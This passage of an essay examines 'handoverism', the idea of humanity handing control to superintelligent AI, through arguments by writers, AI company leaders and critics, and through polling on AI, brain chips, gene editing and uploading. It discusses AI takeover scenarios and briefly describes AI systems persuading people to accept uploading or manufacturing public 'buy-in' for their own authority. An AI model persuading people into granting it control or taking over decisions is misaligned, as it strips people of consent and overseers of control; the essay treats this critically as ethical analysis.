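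### Handing over on purpose

Some people would prefer to give up control to AI. Teslo's essay begins with a man at a large AI company who told her that rule by a superintelligence was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once one existed. She found many people who considered it one of the better futures. She calls this view "handoverism" and describes a future in which humanity survives in comfort but entrusts its direction to AI.

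Teslo's objection applies even if the AI is not cruel. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or where most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that people could remain useful to one another once AI had permanently displaced their work. She does not claim to know that any of this will happen, and says people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects.

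Her main example is an essay by the writer Scott Alexander. He would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning it reliably had good aims. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes feeling the same dismay at this as at Musk's post. Alexander has also written, in a passage that Torres quotes, that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The worry about an early grave is serious, since people now alive will die without better medicine. But permanent childhood is a strange worry to raise in favour of handover, because a wiser being would then manage humanity's affairs as an adult manages a child's.

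People could in principle consent to a handover. An adult can sign a power of attorney that lets a relative manage her money, and cancel it while she still has capacity. If people could cancel the AI's authority in the same way, the handover would not be complete. If they could not, those who agreed would be bound permanently, and so would their descendants. Mill thought that people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. A benevolent AI is not a slave owner, but a permanent handover to it raises the same difficulty, because it would also end people's freedom to choose.

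The phrase "to our own satisfaction" also does not specify whose satisfaction counts. If the AI's builders decided that it was safe, everyone else would be relying on a judgment they could not check or reverse. Even if the AI followed everyone's deepest commitments, it would not respect what Enoch calls their sovereignty.

### Moral progress and votes for machines

Forethought, a research organisation, has published an argument for handover that does not appeal to people's own good. According to the piece, AIs risk locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans, so if people hand over control, they should choose AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. The piece includes the caveat that someone could accept this and still think handover itself a mistake.

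The worry is reasonable, since people in every earlier century held moral beliefs that now seem terrible. But it does not obviously require handing decisions to AIs, because AIs could work out better arguments and leave people to accept or reject them. The hard cases are those where rejecting a good argument harms someone else. If humans were tormenting digital minds, for example, an AI that stopped them would be protecting the victims, and the humans' refusal to consent would have little weight. That would justify the AI in stopping the torment, but not in taking over all other decisions.

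A Forethought discussion adds an argument from democracy. Digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans. If they deserve political rights, a consistent democrat should accept that AIs will hold most of the votes, and so most of the power.

If digital minds could vote, whoever makes them would decide how many voters there are. A company that ran 10 billion digital minds with the same political opinions would outvote all of the world's people, who number about 8.3 billion, and it could create more minds if it lost. Human populations change too slowly for anyone to win elections this way. People who already exist therefore have a strong claim to be heard before anyone creates voters on this scale, even if those voters would have rights of their own.

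### The dispute among AI companies

On 25 November 2026, Axios published Mills's report on a disagreement between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its rivals about handing authority to AI. According to her sources, some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. They reason that once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, withholding control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people should use once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers.

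Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn things over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

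Other executives were already objecting to handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be "okay" with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He said the report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the first a terrible idea and had a "mixed" view of the second.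 For instance, he said automation might need to slow down so that people have time to adapt to losing their jobs, and that there might need to be limits on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

Amodei's distinction is a good one. For example, an AI surgeon with a perfect record would have no more right to overrule Georgette Malette than her doctor had. Passengers in self-driving cars likewise still choose where to go. Supporters of a law against human driving could defend this restriction by citing the danger that drivers pose to others, without claiming that people should defer to the car's judgment.

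Some of Amodei's earlier remarks, which raised the possibility of an AI-run economy, are harder to reconcile with his disavowal of handover. An AI that decides how to share out a whole economy's resources is governing, even if someone calls this a task. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address those remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubted that the 2023 slide had gone through full corporate approval. Mowshowitz's reading seems fairer, since Amodei presented the AI-run economy as one possibility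 among several.

Amodei's beliefs may matter less than what his company and its rivals are building. If Mowshowitz is right, an executive could sincerely oppose handover and still bring it about. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligence. He thinks most company leaders know that people do not want handover, but have no better plan. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has proposed using AI systems to monitor other AIs so that humans stay in control. According to Mowshowitz, this would require limiting the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that.

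OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, argues that keeping people in control is a reason to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that companies should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is a little harsh, since a threshold that a company could fail to pass would be a real limit. But evolving limits protect people only if someone other than the companies decides when to move them.

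### Deaths from delay, and rivals who would not wait

The companies have two main arguments for continuing without first obtaining everyone's agreement. One is that a superintelligence might save many of the people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die every year, so a year's delay would lead to 60 million avoidable deaths if a superintelligence could have prevented them all, which is the assumption most favourable to speed. But if a hurried project has some chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive, a delay can also save lives by lowering that chance. On average, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance by more than 60 million divided by 8.3 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

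The number of deaths alone is therefore not a reason to move faster, and it does not determine who may take the risk. A dying patient may choose a dangerous experimental drug for herself, but nobody can build a superintelligence that affects only one patient. People who die while others wait for better safeguards have not agreed to the delay either, so neither course has everyone's consent.

The other argument is that a rival would build it anyway. Amodei has written that democracies should have powerful AI so they can resist autocracies. Altman made a commercial version of the argument at a staff meeting, according to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), an article in 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) that relays reporting by The Information. He described three ways to govern superintelligence: an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, a merger of the leading companies,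 or a single company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. He preferred the first and rejected the third, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree.

If this is true, a company that stopped would change who built the superintelligence but not whether anyone did. That may excuse the company for taking part, although each company that uses the excuse helps make it true for the others. It also gives the company a strong reason to support binding rules for everybody, as some companies do. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that Amodei had called for coordination between companies and governments, including authoritarian ones, while acknowledging how hard it would be to get China to cooperate. OpenAI supported mandatory national safety requirements. Other technology leaders disliked the suggestion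 that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

### Building superintelligence without asking

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the companies have no right to proceed, and calls building a superintelligence without the people's permission "a form of tyranny". In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in Truthdig in September 2026, Torres argued that the companies talk about democracy but never asked the public whether to build the technology. In 2016, Altman said that if he were not involved in OpenAI himself, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. He also said OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governing board, but it never created one.

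Torres supports this by comparing AI companies to a hypothetical fertiliser company in Toronto that announces its new compound might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop that company. Amodei has put the chance of disaster from AI at 25 per cent, and Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 20 per cent, yet their companies continue to develop it.

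The analogy is strong because it does not depend on what anybody thinks of chatbots. People who live near a dangerous fertiliser factory are entitled to protection whatever they think of its product. Amodei could reply that his company is safer than the one that would replace it, and that its product might save millions of lives. Those are points for a regulator to weigh, and a fertiliser company would not be allowed to weigh them alone. Torres's complaint about existing products is weaker. Companies released chatbots without a vote, but they released most other inventions that way too. Most people who use chatbots have chosen to, although others have to live with the effects.

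In October Torres asked how a handover might happen and whether it could lead to war. Torres described this as a scenario and opposed any response beyond debate and persuasion. Torres claims that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want a superintelligence to take over. That is an exaggeration, since the 8.3 billion include Faggella and Alexander, but supporters of a takeover are surely a very small group. Torres also doubts that other people would change their minds if they understood the promised future better. Those who expect this are offering hypothetical consent on behalf of billions of people whom they could ask.

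The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would require developers to ask the public. In *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, Alvy (2025) lists the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and several Turing Award winners among the statement's thousands of signatories. Alvy also mocks the statement, comparing a ban on superintelligence to a ban on rain in Galicia.

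The second condition, public buy-in, is separate from the first, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe. Similarly, the Ontario court did not require Malette's decision to satisfy her doctor. But buy-in is weaker than consent because it does not give each person a veto. Such a veto would have made the prohibition permanent.

The statement does not define how much support counts as strong, or whose support is needed. Even a majority of the world's population might include few people from some of the countries most affected. A defender can answer that an imprecise condition is still useful when nobody is close to meeting it. The details would matter once support approached a majority, and governments could settle them before then.

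A supporter of rapid progress could complain that the statement requires buy-in for superintelligence but not for the prohibition, which would deny possible cures to people who want them. Building a superintelligence should require more agreement than pausing, because a legislature can repeal a prohibition, while withdrawing a superintelligence may be impossible. Even so, people who are dying now would lose a chance at a cure during a pause.

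Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that companies could create the buy-in themselves. AI systems that talk to a billion people every day might persuade them to agree, as Celest-A.I. persuaded its players to upload, or people might approve because their jobs and hospitals already depended on AI. The buy-in would count as agreement only if it came from people who could still say no without losing their livelihoods, and who had heard the case from someone other than the AI they were being asked to approve.

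## What surveys show about who wants these futures

Premise 1 of the consent objection is true if even one person refuses, so surveys are mainly useful for showing how many people would probably refuse. They are also relevant to the claim that people would want these futures if they understood them better.

### Futures that developers describe as successes

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, about futures that AI companies present as success. Teslo (2026) published the main results in *Building an unpopular world* on 28 November.

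| Subject of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI | Oppose | 72% |
| Major decisions | Humans should make all of them | 68% |
| A future run by AI | Negative view | 67% |
| A world without work | Oppose | 65% |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | Reject | 59% |
| A button that stops AI from advancing | Would push it | 58% |
| Superintelligent AI agents | None should exist | 45% |

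Most of these questions are about life after the technology has worked, so fear of extinction can't fully explain the answers. At least 14 per cent rejected living under superintelligent AI but didn't say that it should not exist, which suggests that some people distinguish between a superintelligence existing and governing.

The result on work is harder to interpret. Only 20 per cent welcomed a world without it, and 15 per cent were unsure, but some respondents may have pictured more leisure while others pictured losing their homes. In an earlier Blue Rose poll, 12,000 Americans considered a world in which machines did almost all paid work. Ramamurti concluded from that poll, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, that people want the gains shared broadly and equally. Some of the remaining 65 per cent might therefore accept a world without work if they trusted the arrangements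 for sharing its income.

The button probably exaggerates how many people want AI to stop for good, because it doesn't offer the option of slowing down, which many who would push it might prefer. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered American adults four options in September, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on another September poll, likewise reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

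ITIF, a technology policy think tank, has also accused Blue Rose of bias. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) called the firm's March 2026 AI survey a Democratic Party messaging document, noting that its last slide was about which rhetoric most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF was criticising a different survey, and other pollsters have since found similar attitudes. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

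In late September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered American voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the opposition may depend on this expected loss of control, and could weaken if developers showed that people would stay in charge. Someone proposing to hand control to AI could not offer that reassurance.

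Polls by campaign groups require more cautious reading. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". Someone who agrees could still welcome a superintelligence developed with those safeguards.

Americans are also more sceptical of AI than most of the world. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic, and those in North America and Europe have lower expectations. But people can like today's AI tools without endorsing rule by a superintelligence. Where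 pollsters outside the United States have asked directly about smarter-than-human AI, the answers are closer to those Americans give. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent of British adults said they would support banning the development of such AI.

### What the builders expect and the public does not

If the public rejects these futures out of ignorance, people who know the technology better might be able to explain what the public is missing. Anthropic compared the two groups in August 2026. Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed 10,980 American adults from an online panel between 11 and 23 August, and Anthropic put most of the same questions to 1,334 of its staff. In both surveys, people estimated when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for them.

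The groups surveyed in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while only 5 per cent of American workers thought so about theirs.

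The comparison is slightly uneven because the public could answer "don't know" and staff could not, as Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public did so, depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 per cent. Neither the excluded answers nor this rise comes close to closing the gap between the public and staff.

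These are expectations, not wishes, but they matter to the reply that a wiser person would agree. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. If the staff are right and the public comes to share their forecasts, Americans might therefore expect more unemployment than they do now, and most already dislike the idea of a world without work. The link comes from comparing different people, so we can't tell from it how any one person's views would change. Still, it gives no reason to think the public would like the future more if it understood what the builders understand.

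Better information might also make people more hopeful. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48 per cent ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Many people evidently want the cures without the other changes that AI might bring. Whether that is possible is partly a technical question. Teslo asks whether the unpopular changes follow from building AI at the present speed.

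### Chips, genes and uploads

Opinion about changes to the body is easier to relate to consent, because a person can answer for herself. General questions can still mislead, because someone who expects humanity to pass its limits, as transhumanists hope, may think some of those limits should stay. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 65.9 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", and 59.4 per cent agreed that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter agreed with both.

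In March 2016 the Pew Research Center surveyed 4,726 American adults about particular enhancements. Asked about a brain chip that would greatly improve concentration and information processing, 32 per cent said they would want it and 66 per cent said they would not. Respondents split almost evenly, 48 per cent to 50, on editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease.

Pew surveyed 10,260 people on the subject again in November 2021. This time 20 per cent wanted a chip that would help them process information faster and more accurately, and 78 per cent did not. The fall from 32 to 20 per cent may not reflect a change of mind, because Pew had changed its descriptions. Support was much higher for using the same kind of chip as a treatment, and 77 per cent favoured using it to help paralysed people move. The split on gene editing had barely changed since the earlier survey.

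Many respondents also expected the kind of pressure that Anna and Ben face. In 2021, 60 per cent thought people would feel pressure to get a chip if chips became widespread, and 73 per cent thought parents would feel pressure to edit their babies' genes. Some transhumanists promise that everyone will be free to decline, but most of the public expects declining to be uncomfortable. Most people also said that a chip would be more acceptable if its user could turn its effects on and off, which is close to what made the Dutch patient's choice much easier to trust.

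There is much less research on uploading. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published four studies in which a total of 952 participants read about a scientist transferring his or her own mind into a machine and judged whether this was morally acceptable. People who were more sensitive to sexual disgust, or who cared more about moral purity, tended to condemn it, while people who knew more science fiction tended to approve. In 2021 the group reported that Machiavellian people, who are more willing to manipulate others, were also more approving.

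These studies don't show what share of any population would upload, because they did not use national samples. They also don't show that reading science fiction makes people approve of uploading, since people who already like such ideas may choose to read it. The scientist in the story volunteered, so participants who condemned the upload were not objecting to a lack of consent.

A refusal to be uploaded still counts if it comes from disgust, just as a refusal of an injection still counts if it comes from a fear of needles. A supporter of forced uploading might cite the findings to dismiss refusals as mere disgust, but approval has psychological causes too, and few supporters would want to discount every "yes" from people who score high in Machiavellianism.

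### Whether opinion follows experience

Supporters of new technologies often reply that people dislike what they have not tried, and point to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought making "test-tube babies" was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, about 60 per cent of Americans favoured the procedure and just over a quarter opposed it. More than half said they would use it if they could not have a child otherwise. In 2024, 82 per cent told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable.

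The pollsters asked different questions in 1969 and 1978, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. People may have learned facts that answered their objections, or they may have become used to something that once shocked them. The later opinion has more authority than the earlier one only if the shift came from learning.

IVF probably involved both. A healthy baby was good evidence against the fear that IVF would produce deformed children, and people learned this within weeks, before they had time to get used to the procedure. But no birth could show whether IVF was against God's will. The moral question about embryos is also still open. In the same 2024 poll, 49 per cent thought it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created through IVF, and 43 per cent thought it wrong. Since clinics routinely create more embryos than they use, many people seem to have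 accepted IVF without settling whether part of it is wrong.

Experience can also turn people against a technology, as when American support for nuclear power fell after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI may be another example. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose to 72 per cent, from 50 per cent in November 2024. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

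*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,505 American adults in May. Users were far more likely to say that AI had improved their critical thinking (42 per cent) than that it had worsened it (8 per cent). But when respondents had to choose whether AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" or help people find more, 64 per cent chose the first and 36 per cent the second. The lack of a middle option may have inflated both figures, but the results still suggest that people can like using AI and fear the future it is leading to.

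Survey results for young adults count against the expectation that people will accept AI as they get used to it. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 36 per cent of users under 30 had built their own AI agent, compared with 20 per cent of all users, so young adults ought to be the most accustomed to the technology. But Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI cooled this year after two years of improvement, and that the change was especially pronounced among young adults. Using AI may have taught them something about it, or they may just be more affected because they are looking for jobs.

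The success of uploading would also be harder to see than that of IVF. Anyone could see that Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was healthy. Cheerful interviews with the first upload would reassure people who feared that uploads would be miserable, but should not reassure anyone who thinks uploads are copies. If people in that second group changed their minds after a few years of talking to uploads, it would more likely be because they had got used to them. IVF is a poor precedent for compulsion in any case, because the public came to approve of a treatment for people who wanted it, and nobody who still objected had to use it.

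### What a poll answer can count for

A favourable survey answer is not consent, because the respondent has usually heard only a sentence or two about something that does not exist, cannot ask about the risks, and has no reason to think her answer authorises anything. A surgeon would still need consent to implant a brain chip in someone who told Pew in 2021 that she would want one.

Some survey answers hardly express an opinion. Around 1980, researchers in Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and about a third gave an opinion on it when the question did not offer "don't know" as an answer. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns of related difficulties with AI, because the concept is varied and changing and people hold several kinds of attitudes toward it. Two respondents who reject "superintelligent AI" may be rejecting quite different things.

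For the same reasons, an anonymous "no" in a poll is usually weaker than a refusal like the one on Georgette Malette's card. It is better to treat the 59 per cent who reject a world run by superintelligent AI as people who have not consented and would probably refuse if asked properly. That is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who says these people would agree.

A majority cannot consent to uploading on Clara's behalf, or refuse a brain chip on behalf of the minority who want one. The 20 per cent who wanted a chip in Pew's 2021 survey would amount to about 50 million American adults, and other respondents' distaste for the idea is not a reason to stop them. The effect on people who compete with them for jobs might be a reason, but Pew's question about who wanted a chip did not measure that.
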